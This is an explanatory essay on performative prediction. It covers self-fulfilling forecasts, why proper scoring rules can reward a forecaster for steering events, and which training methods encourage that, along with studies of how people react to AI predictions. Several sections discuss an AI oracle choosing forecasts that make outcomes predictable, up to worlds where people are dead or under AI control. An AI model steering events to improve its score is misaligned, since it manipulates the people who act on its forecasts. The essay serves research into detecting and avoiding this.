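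For example, suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the north or the south of a country, and people in its path want to buy generators. Northerners know where it will hit, but southerners don't. If southerners stay uninformed, they buy a moderate number of generators either way. The price is $650 if the storm is heading north, because northerners buy a lot, and $550 if it is heading south, because northerners buy few. If everyone knows where the storm will hit, total demand is the same in both cases and the price is $600.

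A forecaster who also knows the storm's path can't publish forecasts that are right for both a northern and a southern storm. If she publishes $650 for a northern storm and $550 for a southern one, southerners can work out the path from her forecast, and the price will be $600 either way. If she publishes $600 in both cases, southerners learn nothing, and the price will be $650 for a northern storm or $550 for a southern one. Other numbers don't work either, because any two different forecasts would reveal the path, and a single forecast can't match both $650 and $550.

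The reaction jumps here because even a one-cent difference between the two forecasts would reveal where the storm was going. A forecaster who didn't know the storm's path could correctly say that $650 and $550 were equally likely. Having data on the path makes a correct forecast impossible. This could be a particular problem for AI forecasters, since one of their main advantages is the amount of data they can use.

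### Finding a self-consistent forecast

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe her. In the wheat example, if only half the farmers believe the forecast and the rest expect last year's price of $12, the correct forecast is $9.60 rather than $10. The correct forecast changes again if the forecaster becomes more trusted.

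Forecast errors can have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 paper in which the economist K. W. Rothschild studied a similar market over several seasons. With perfect public forecasts, the price swung less and less until it settled. With imperfect forecasts, the price never reached equilibrium.

Sometimes the forecaster needs to know less. In Palacio-Vera's model, people adjust their expectations after seeing what others did. If enough of them are "hermits", who avoid the crowd, and people correct only part of their error each time, the group settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast. Under those conditions, drivers choosing between two equally good routes would end up split about evenly, whether or not they believed a forecast of an even split. But if they were all hermits and corrected their whole error each day, they would keep swinging from one route to the other.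 The forecast also has to allow enough time for people to settle, and the model leaves out the thresholds that cause much of the difficulty in other cases.

For a single continuous reaction, the forecaster could search for a self-consistent forecast by testing different forecasts on similar events. In the petrol example, she might publish 50% in many towns and find that 45% of them had shortages. Because the outcome was below the forecast, a self-consistent forecast must lie between 0% and 50%. She could then try 25%, see whether the outcome was above or below it, and keep halving the range. Seven tests would narrow the range to less than one percentage point if she could measure each outcome exactly. This works even if the slope is too steep for repeated correction.

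The measurement is the hard part. Results from 100 towns would tell the forecaster the chance of a shortage after a given forecast only to within about ten percentage points either way. The towns would also have to react alike, and keep reacting the same way throughout the experiment. She can't run the test at all for a one-off event such as a war or a presidential election.

Perdomo offers a method that works even if the reaction function jumps and the forecaster knows nothing about it. A learning algorithm makes a forecast for each case, observes the outcome and adjusts. The final forecaster picks at random among the forecasting rules the algorithm used along the way. Its calibration error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many cases. The method also needs many similar cases, and its forecasts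 may be as uninformative as the random choices near 50%.

Finding a consistent set of predictions can be much harder when they affect one another. Companies often deal with changing behaviour by retraining a model on data its last version helped produce, which is a form of repeated correction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which this retraining settles down. A number that combines how strongly the data respond to the model with how strongly the model responds to the data must be less than 1, much like the slope in the petrol example.

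Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the strength of the feedback is even slightly above that limit of 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists don't expect any fast method to solve that problem in general. The difficulty remains even if the data respond linearly to the model. These are worst cases, so some real systems may be much easier, but a proof that a stable model exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

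If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the one the search method reaches may be arbitrary. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that with repeated correction, the result can depend on the starting point. In the bank example with the jump, a forecaster who starts at 29% ends at 5%, and one who starts at 30% ends at 95%. Both final forecasts are honest and equally accurate, so a forecaster who wants to choose between them deliberately has to consider whether the bank ought to survive.

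## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would predict

A forecaster whose forecasts affect events may get the best score by announcing something she knows is wrong. This can happen even if there is exactly one self-consistent forecast and she knows what it is. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the chance of the event stays the same whatever she announces.

### The petrol shortage

In the earlier petrol example, publishing a forecast of *p* made the chance of a shortage *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, and the only self-consistent forecast was 40%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is *f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1*p*.

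The forecaster gets the best score by announcing 0%. The chance of a shortage will then be 20%, and her expected score will be 0.20. If she honestly announces 40%, her expected score will be 0.24, which is worse.

As before, the score is the sum of a penalty for inaccuracy, (*p* − *f*(*p*))², and the event's irreducible uncertainty, *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)). But here her forecast affects both.

| Published forecast | Chance of a shortage | Penalty for inaccuracy | Irreducible uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
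|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

By announcing 0% instead of 40%, she accepts a penalty of 0.04 for inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of uncertainty.

The Brier score does not depend on whether anyone wants the event to happen. Drivers might be glad of the dishonest forecast about the shortage, because it halves the risk of one. But if the same equation gave the chance that a charity appeal reaches its target, the best-scoring forecast would still be 0%, and it would halve the appeal's chance of success.

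### The pull towards certainty

If the reaction function is smooth and the best-scoring forecast *p* is strictly between 0% and 100%, then *p* − *f*(*p*) equals the function's slope at *p* multiplied by *p* − 0.5. The forecaster is therefore honest only if that slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%.

The best-scoring forecast is more extreme than the truth when forecasts tend to fulfil themselves (a positive slope), and less extreme when they tend to defeat themselves. Suppose the chance of a serious epidemic is 0.9 − 0.5*p*, because people take more precautions after a higher forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, but 57.5% scores slightly better. The lower forecast leads people to take fewer precautions, which raises the chance of an epidemic to 61.25%. That is slightly further from 50%, so the outcome is slightly easier to predict.

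If two forecasts are both self-consistent, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may have no reason to prefer one. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 5% and 95% were both correct and had the same expected score of 0.0475, so something other than accuracy has to determine whether the bank survives.

If the bank's risk without a run is 10% instead of 5%, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 95% still scores 0.0475. A forecaster who cared only about her score would forecast 95% and set off the run.

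*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson, gives a smoother example. When a newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* of a bank run, the actual probability becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, but none of them has the best Brier score (lower is better). The best low forecast is about 3%, which leads to an 8% chance of a run and a score of 0.078. A forecast of 100% does better, with a 94.6% chance of a run and a score of 0.054.

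The forecast with the best expected Brier score can also lead to a bad result when no forecast is correct. In the earlier example, a school helps only students whose forecast risk of dropping out is above 50%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25 and leaves the student without help. A forecast of 51% would get the student help, but its expected score is slightly worse, at 0.258.

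Some AI safety researchers worry about this incentive in an oracle, an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. In an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue that life is so chaotic that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under an AI's control. Those outcomes are far more extreme than any in these examples, and an oracle that can only publish forecasts can cause only what people's reactions to them would produce.

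Hudson and Treutlein point out that people will usually refuse to fulfill a forecast that their own actions will harm them. But they add that people may fulfill such a forecast when it is in their individual interest, as when investors sell shares because they expect prices to fall.

### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Other scoring rules don't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues consider strictly proper rules, under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score if the forecaster can't affect the event. They show that for every such rule, and every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores better.

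To see why, suppose the chance of an event always becomes whatever the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then self-consistent, and under the Brier score she should announce 0% or 100%, which leave no uncertainty. If her influence is slightly weaker, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.04 + 0.9*p*, the only self-consistent forecast is 40%, with an expected score of 0.24. She still does better by announcing 0%, which gives the event a 4% chance and her an expected score of 0.04 (lower is better).

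Such cases aren't rare. The researchers also prove that if a smooth reaction function is chosen at random, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has zero probability of also being self-consistent. This assumes that the random choice doesn't favour any particular values or slopes. The theorem doesn't cover reaction functions that are completely flat in places, like the one in the bank example with two correct forecasts.

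The error may still be small. For the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the event's true probability is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. If changing the forecast by ten percentage points changes the event's probability by at most one point, the slope is at most 0.1 and the gap is at most five points. In the petrol example, the slope was 0.5, so the gap could have been as large as 25 points. It was 20, because the forecaster announced 0% and the chance was 20%.

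The logarithmic score rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It allows less than half as much error. In the petrol example, the best forecast under this score is about 18%, and the chance of a shortage is then about 29%. The forecaster won't announce 0%, because she would receive an infinite penalty if a shortage occurred. Developers use the same score when they first train language models to predict text.

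For yes-or-no events, designers can make the error as small as they like if they know the steepest possible slope, but the rules that achieve this are impractical. Suppose the slope could be as high as 0.5 and the error must stay below one percentage point. With an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues propose, the penalty for a small mistake must be about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn very little about forecasting events with even odds. The researchers prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar problem.

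With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, this error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

To see how large typical errors might be, the researchers generated 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the forecast with the best Brier score in 948 cases. On average, that forecast differed from the true probabilities by the equivalent of moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. But they chose the functions for convenience and didn't measure anyone's reactions. For a forecast that hardly anyone sees, the slope and the incentive to distort the forecast are both close to zero.

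### Stable and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers describe the same conflict in terms of whole models. In 2020 Perdomo, Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic defined a model as performatively stable if no other model would score better on the data that the first model produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would score better when each is judged on the data it produces itself. For a single forecast scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

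The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same equations could describe pupils taking an exam. Suppose half the pupils have good records and, if forecast a 50% chance of passing, would pass 70% of the time, while the other half would pass 30% of the time. A pupil's chance of passing rises by one point for every four points the forecast is above 50%, and falls by one point for every four points it is below.

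| Forecasts for the two groups | Actual pass rates | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable model: 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model: 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model is wrong by ten points for every pupil, but it scores better because it makes the results more predictable, partly by making the weaker pupils less likely to pass.

Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1, which is the exact form of the condition given earlier. *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change, and *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio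 is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least about 1,000.

For a single probability and the Brier score, *β* and *γ* are equal, so this condition requires the slope of the reaction function to be less than 1 in absolute value, as for repeated correction in the petrol example.

Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions doesn't hold. For instance, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best choice on any set of data is at one end of the allowed range. A model that starts anywhere except the stable point can then jump between the ends forever, even if it barely affects the data.

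When a model has only a weak effect on the data, its stable and optimal versions are close together, provided the loss function is well behaved. With stronger effects, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore develops methods that look for the optimal model directly. In the example with *f*(*p*) = 0.04 + 0.9*p*, retraining would converge to 40%, where the score is six times the lowest possible.

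The optimal model is usually harder to find than a stable one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, developers can check that a model is stable by looking only at the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, they have to know what data every other model would produce. Small improvements may also lead away from the optimal model. If the reaction function is a straight line with a slope between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges, but the best score is at 0% or 100%, so the self-consistent forecast isn't the best one unless it is also 0% or 100%.

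This difficulty protects somewhat against steering, because a developer might have to publish many bad forecasts to learn how people react. But Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate those reactions well enough can find a nearly optimal model without experimenting on anyone. So an AI system that was very good at predicting people might find such a model too.

### What different training methods reward

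Whether training an AI forecaster encourages steering depends on how the training uses the score. Suppose developers publish the system's petrol forecasts in many similar towns and record which towns have shortages. After each result, the training software moves the forecast a small fraction of the way towards 100% if there was a shortage, or towards 0% if there wasn't. When the forecast is 10%, shortages occur in 25% of towns, so the average adjustment is upwards. When it is 40%, shortages occur in 40% of towns, so the adjustments balance and the system settles on this self-consistent forecast.

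This method treats each outcome as given and adjusts the forecast to fit it better. The software differentiates the expected Brier score while holding *f*(*p*) fixed, which gives 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), or *p* − 0.4. This is zero at 40%. Researchers call the method a stop-gradient because the calculation ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. If the software included that effect, it would differentiate 0.2 + 0.1*p* and get 0.1 for every forecast, so it would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0%.

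Reinforcement learning can account for the effect of forecasts on drivers without an equation for it. The system tries different forecasts, and training makes the ones that earn better scores more likely. Over many towns, forecasts of 0% would average 0.20 and forecasts of 40% would average 0.24, where lower is better. The system would therefore learn to forecast 0%, although nobody had told it that forecasts affect drivers.

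Neither method rewards steering if the outcomes are already fixed when the system makes its forecasts, as they are with questions about past events.

| Training method | Forecasts can't affect the outcomes | Forecasts affect the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Move each forecast towards the outcome | Rewards honest forecasts | Leads towards self-consistent forecasts |
| Reinforce the forecasts that score best | Rewards honest forecasts | Can reward steering |

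The upper right-hand result holds only if training converges. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the starting point may determine which one the system reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than choosing the forecast that makes the world most predictable, but the system could still reach the forecast that ruins the bank.

Two ways of measuring regret differ in the same way. Suppose the petrol forecaster always says 0%, and 20% of towns have shortages. If her employer takes the outcomes as given, a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16 instead of 0.20, so she has reason to regret her forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret of this kind approaches zero in the long run only if the average forecasting error does too. But if her employer accounts for the effect of announcing 20%, the chance of a shortage rises to 30% and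 her score to 0.22, so she has no reason to regret saying 0%.

They also model a prediction market, where the price is close to a self-consistent forecast as long as each trader has only a small share of the market. Such a trader can't move the price enough to profit from the price's effect on the event.

Developers could reward steering without meaning to. Suppose a company trains 50 versions of a forecaster by the safer method, publishes forecasts from all of them and keeps the version with the best live record. If the forecasts affect events, this selection favours any version that happens to make events more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar point about automated searches for better learning algorithms.

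### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published on the forum LessWrong in October 2019, presents several of these arguments as a debate. The staff of a company developing a powerful prediction machine disagree about what it will do. An intern worries that if the machine predicts a rise in stocks, people will buy and cause the rise, and that predicting a fall could likewise cause a fall. The machine would then have to choose between two predictions, either of which would prove correct if made.

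A mathematician replies that the machine doesn't plan ahead to get a better score, because its training only makes its answers more like what has already happened. This is the stop-gradient argument. The machine might therefore never find a self-fulfilling answer. Its training may not converge, and it could cycle between answers instead.

An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, whose traders profit by knowing something others don't. A trader can also get that advantage by secretly causing a surprising event. If parts of the machine compete to make the best predictions, they may have an incentive to make the world less predictable for one another.

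That incentive is the opposite of the Brier score's pull towards certainty, and it could affect a forecaster whose reward depends on beating rivals. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be correct, so a forecaster rewarded only for her own Brier score has no preference between them. But if she is rewarded for beating rivals who have all said 5%, saying the same would only tie with them. If she says 95% and depositors believe her, she can expect to beat them by 0.81 points.

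Demski didn't intend any character to be completely right. The story is useful because it separates questions that are easy to confuse, such as whether a self-fulfilling answer exists, whether training will find it, and whether anything in the system gains from choosing it.

### Learning from questions a forecaster couldn't affect

A model trained only on questions it could not affect could learn either of two rules. It could learn to predict what will really happen, including the effect of its forecast, or what would happen if it said nothing. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own predictions. Both rules give the same answers on the training questions, so training doesn't determine which one the model will follow when its forecasts start to affect events.

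A model that states its honest estimate and one that chooses whatever forecast will score best can give different answers when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose both face a question with two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 30%, meaning that each would be the true probability if announced. The expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.21, and lower is better, so the score-seeking model picks 80%. Either forecast would be an honest estimate, so the honest model needs some other way to choose.

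A model might also optimize for more than its score on the current question. If it optimized for its total score over all future questions, it could give answers that led people to ask easier ones. It might also use later answers to make earlier forecasts come true, if it optimized for the accuracy of its past forecasts. Training on separate past questions doesn't reward either behavior, but it doesn't rule them out.

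Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect honest reporting. An honest model and a score-seeking one both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-seeking one also has to decide what to announce. This extra step doesn't help on past questions, so training may favour the simpler rule of reporting the estimates. They also think it plausible that models will learn to treat each question separately. But they think a model that ignores all of its own influence is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one reliably.

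Their argument depends on how models generalise, which is an empirical question they don't test. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to how models generalise, but a large model may already be able to predict people's reactions for other purposes, in which case using that ability in its forecasts would take little extra work.

### Today's AI forecasters

An AI forecaster can steer events deliberately only if people react to its forecasts, it can predict those reactions, and it chooses its forecasts partly for the score they will earn. A system that learned by trial and error might need only people who react to its forecasts and training that rewards its scores on live forecasts.

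Current systems mostly don't meet these conditions. Developers first train language models on text that already exists, so no prediction can change the next word. The questions that Chandak and colleagues drew from old news articles had fixed answers, so training on them rewarded honest forecasts. AI forecasts hardly affect the events in most public tests.

But these models were trained on a great deal of text about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, so they may be able to infer that a published forecast will affect an event. It is uncertain how they would use that inference. When a user asks for a forecast, they may simply give their best estimate of what will happen, without trying to improve a score.

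The risk would grow if developers trained a system on live results after many people were already acting on its forecasts. Adjusting the forecasts towards the outcomes would tend to make them self-consistent. Rewarding the best live scores, or repeatedly keeping the versions with the best records, could teach the system to steer outcomes. Outsiders might struggle to tell which method the developers had used, since they could describe either as training the system to be accurate.

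The evidence on steering so far comes from theory and simulations. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors tested retraining on a real credit data set, but they simulated how borrowers would respond to the model. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best-scoring forecasts directly rather than training an AI system to find them.

Researchers could test this directly by putting language models in a simulated town where the chance of a petrol shortage follows the equation above. They could train some models by moving their forecasts towards the outcomes and others by rewarding good scores, then see whether the forecasts approached 40% or 0%. To find out what existing training has taught a model, they could take a copy that hasn't been trained in the simulation, explain how the town reacts to forecasts, and ask it for one. An answer of 0% would be a warning sign, and 40% would be more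 reassuring, but the model might still behave differently with real forecasts whose effects nobody had explained to it.

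## Measured effects of predictions on behaviour

How much a forecast can change an event depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. The examples so far have assumed the strength of that reaction, for instance that the chance of a petrol shortage rises by half a point for every point added to the forecast. Researchers have measured some real reactions, mostly in online games and surveys. They have also tested whether AI models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. Several effects are clear, but each study covers only part of the path from a forecast to an outcome.

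### The two-box game

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only Box B. Before the player chooses, an AI system supposedly predicts the choice, and the prediction determines what is in Box B.

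| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The researchers told players that the contents were already fixed and that their actions couldn't change them. Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the AI predicted. But a player who thinks the AI is usually right may expect $3 from taking only Box B and $1 from taking both. Naito and Shirado treat taking one box as a sign that the prediction has affected the player's reasoning, not as a mistake, because philosophers disagree about which choice is rational.

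In the first study, half of the 200 players saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. The other half saw a wheel that supposedly filled Box B at random. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group. The second study, with 601 players, found a larger gap. With a random device, 15.3% took only Box B. With an AI predictor, the share was 45.0% among players who had no contact with it and 42.0% among those who first chatted with a bot that asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck, then hinted that it knew what they would do. The chat made no significant difference, so merely mentioning an AI predictor seems to have been enough to change players' choices.

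Naito and Shirado combined the two studies and found that an AI predictor multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so people were not 3.39 times as likely to do so. If 15.3% would take only Box B with a random device, an odds ratio of 3.39 raises the figure to about 38%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the method assumes that both studies measured the same underlying effect, but their separate odds ratios were about 2.0 and 4.3.

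Players in the AI groups would win 10.7% less than if they had always taken both boxes if the AI always predicted "only Box B", and 42.9% less if it always predicted "both boxes". However, 18% of players in the random groups also took only Box B, so the AI accounts for a little over half of either loss.

### What the players believed

Players in the second study's AI groups thought the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. Players with a random device thought it would match about 50% of the time.

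This belief doesn't fully explain their choices. Suppose a player treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability *a*. She expects 3*a* dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − *a*) dollars from taking both. Taking one box is better only if *a* is above two thirds, but the average player's estimate was slightly below that. Players who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than players who took both.

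Naito and Shirado suggest that a second factor matters, namely how far people expect their final choice to match the one they had anticipated. They inferred this factor from the choices rather than measuring it separately.

Some players seem to have tried to outwit the AI. One took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict that they would go for the guaranteed $1. If the AI had predicted that, Box B would have been empty and the player would have won nothing. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from confusion about the rules rather than deference to the AI, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check.

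No AI system predicted anyone's choice in any of these studies. In the first, the program always "predicted" that the player would take only Box B. The studies therefore measure what people do when they think an AI has predicted their behaviour, and can't show whether a forecaster with a real record of accuracy would have more influence. The players in the first two studies also chose without seeing the prediction, and the rules tied their winnings to it. People who read a published forecast know what it is, and they usually aren't paid according to what it predicted about them.

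### Human experts and hypothetical choices

The third study asked 303 people about three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, and it makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The participant must decide whether to accept an interview with another firm. The other two situations involved a mobile data coupon and a freelancing platform.

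People gave up the extra benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Both kinds of prediction therefore influenced people in these situations, but the AI's had less influence than the human expert's, a statistically significant difference (odds ratio 1.67). Some people commented that they distrusted AI or thought it should not make such decisions.

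The comparison with no prediction is harder to interpret. In the job example, the version without a prediction also left out the company's preference for candidates who weren't interviewing elsewhere, so some people may have declined the second interview to act as the company preferred. No money was at stake, so people might choose differently in real life.

### Predictions that became more accurate

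In the last study, 201 people played the box game for five rounds. After each round they saw the AI's prediction and their winnings. The AI predicted "only Box B" for about half of the players and "both boxes" for the rest. Each player's prediction stayed the same in every round, but the share of choices that matched the predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, a gain of about 17 players out of 201.

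The improvement came mainly from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". The share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round in that group and stayed roughly constant in the other.

Naito and Shirado describe this pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it has a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted "both boxes", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only Box B won nothing. The prediction changed what players could win whether or not they believed it. Players would probably learn to take both boxes even if nobody had mentioned a prediction, but the study had no comparison group that could test this.

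Two other findings are harder to explain this way. In the last round, 30.6% of that group still took only Box B, although the box had been empty in all four earlier rounds. That is twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study.

Players' trust in the AI also changed with its record. On average, they estimated its accuracy at about 58% throughout. But the researchers' regression implies that this estimate rose by about one percentage point a round in the group where the predictions increasingly came true, and fell by about 1.3 points a round in the other group. These changes are small but consistent with the earlier argument that forecasts can earn trust by influencing outcomes.

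### Polls and opinions

An opinion poll measures present opinion, but readers often treat it as a forecast and may react to it as they would to one. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for three policies: reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. Later in the survey, the researchers showed them a figure for public support for each policy and asked again. The researchers presented these figures as averages of the best polls, but had drawn them at random between 20% and 80%. They gave participants the true figures at the end.

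Raising the stated support from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by about 8 points. The increase was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing, but only the free trade result was statistically significant on its own. Opinions on free trade did not follow party lines, and many people had no firm view. Across all three policies, people with strong opinions changed their views least.

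Support rose 8 points when reported support rose 60, a slope of about 0.14. Simon's bandwagon example assumed a slope of 0.2, so it was fairly realistic. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that polls could set off cascades in which a majority keeps growing, but their estimate implies that a cascade would soon die out. If a poll overstated support by ten points and people reacted only to the latest poll, support would rise by about 1.4 points. If the next poll were accurate, it would show that rise and leave support only about 0.2 points higher than if nobody had published a poll.

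Other experiments also give mixed results. *Do Polls Influence Opinions?* (2017) tested directly for such a feedback loop by showing later respondents the answers of earlier ones on Syrian refugees and compulsory measles vaccination, and found none. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) found further evidence that media reports of public opinion can reinforce themselves, but only under some conditions.

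Rothschild and Malhotra also told people the probability that a policy would pass, but this had no effect on their opinions. The published article leaves out this test and suggests market prices as a topic for future research, so the finding deserves less weight than the poll result. People in the poll test answered on a scale from 0 to 100 just after seeing a number on the same scale, and they might have drifted towards it without thinking about public opinion. The probability test is some evidence against this, because a probability should then have had a similar effect.

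### Win probabilities and turnout

An election forecast can affect whether people vote without changing their opinions. In a standard political science model, a person votes if *PB* + *D* is greater than *C*, where *P* is the chance that their vote decides the election, *B* is how much they would gain if their side won, *D* is their sense of duty, and *C* is the cost of voting. Suppose a voter puts *B* at $10,000, *D* at $15 and *C* at $20. She votes only if she thinks *P* is above 1 in 2,000. The true chance is usually far lower, but she may overestimate it if the race seems close. A forecast that her candidate is almost certain to win could persuade her to stay at home.

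Westwood, Messing and Lelkes argue in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that races seem less close when forecasts give the chance of winning instead of the vote share. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a margin of error of three points, the candidate has about a 90% chance of winning. The 90% figure makes the race sound nearly settled, even though the expected vote is close.

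The 90% estimate is also easy to get wrong. Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that the total error in polls is often about twice the sampling error pollsters report. If the true margin of error in this example is six points, the chance of winning falls to about 74%.

The researchers tested the two formats on 4,151 members of a US survey panel. People who saw a probability were more certain that the leading candidate would win. About one person in ten confused the probability with the vote share, so they might take an 85% chance of winning to mean 85% of the vote.

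The team then ran a game that simulated elections. Players became less likely to vote as the stated probability of winning moved away from 50%, while forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect.

Evidence from real elections is less direct. In US surveys, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the result. In one field experiment, phone calls that presented a race as closer increased turnout among the people reached. Postcards with similar messages had no effect, including those tested in *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), but the researchers could not check whether anyone had read them.

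Westwood and colleagues also cite a much larger effect from France, where turnout in the overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after mainland exit polls had come out. An exit poll leaves far less doubt than a forecast made weeks earlier, so this probably shows the effect of almost knowing the result.

Many forecasters in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning the US presidential election, and she lost. The forecasts may have been overconfident, or an unlikely event may have happened. The forecasts may also have been partly self-defeating, if they kept some of her supporters at home. *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* acknowledges that the research can't definitively show whether forecasts played a decisive role.

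### How both findings can be right

Rothschild and Malhotra found that polls, but not probabilities, change people's opinions. Westwood and colleagues found that turnout changes in response to probabilities but not vote shares. These results are compatible because forming an opinion is different from deciding whether to vote.

Someone unsure about free trade may reasonably take other people's support as a sign that it is a good idea, or may want to agree with the majority. The probability that a policy will pass is a weaker clue, because it also depends on who controls the legislature and how hard opponents will fight. Someone who has already chosen a candidate doesn't need such clues, but if voting takes an hour, she wants to know whether the result is in doubt. A forecast 90% chance of winning seems to leave much less doubt than a forecast 52% vote share.

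The two reactions can also push the result in opposite directions. Suppose the leader in a two-way race has 52% support. If people follow the majority as strongly as they did in the policy experiment, a published poll might add about 0.3 points to the leader's share. Now suppose a 90% forecast makes the leader's supporters 2.5% less likely to vote and doesn't affect the other side. That would lower the leader's share by about 0.6 points, to 51.4%, so the poll and the forecast together would slightly hurt the leader. If turnout fell equally on both sides, only the gain from the poll would remain. Nobody has measured both effects in the same election, so these figures are only illustrative, and even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

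### The 2024 election markets

Prediction market prices gave people a constantly changing forecast of the 2024 US presidential election. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that such prices can influence events by giving donors, journalists and politicians a shared reference point. A donor may privately doubt that a candidate can win but keep giving while others do. Once everyone can see that the candidate's price is low, the donor may expect the others to stop.

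Before Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump on 27 June 2024, prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied about a 19% chance that Biden would withdraw from the presidential race. That rose to 33% during the debate and about 50% the next day. Biden withdrew on 21 July.

Nechepurenko claims that this change became part of how donors and party figures judged Biden's prospects, but accepts that the evidence can't show whether it hastened his withdrawal. Those people had also watched the debate, read the polls and talked to one another. If Biden would have withdrawn when he did without the market, its forecast was accurate but not self-fulfilling.

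To predict which price changes will influence people, Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index. It is the product of three numbers:

- **Persistence** compares price changes over 30 minutes with changes over 5 minutes. It is above 1 if price moves tend to continue and below 1 if they tend to reverse.
- **Consensus** is the gap between the amounts bought and sold, as a share of all trading. It is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if all the trading is in one direction.
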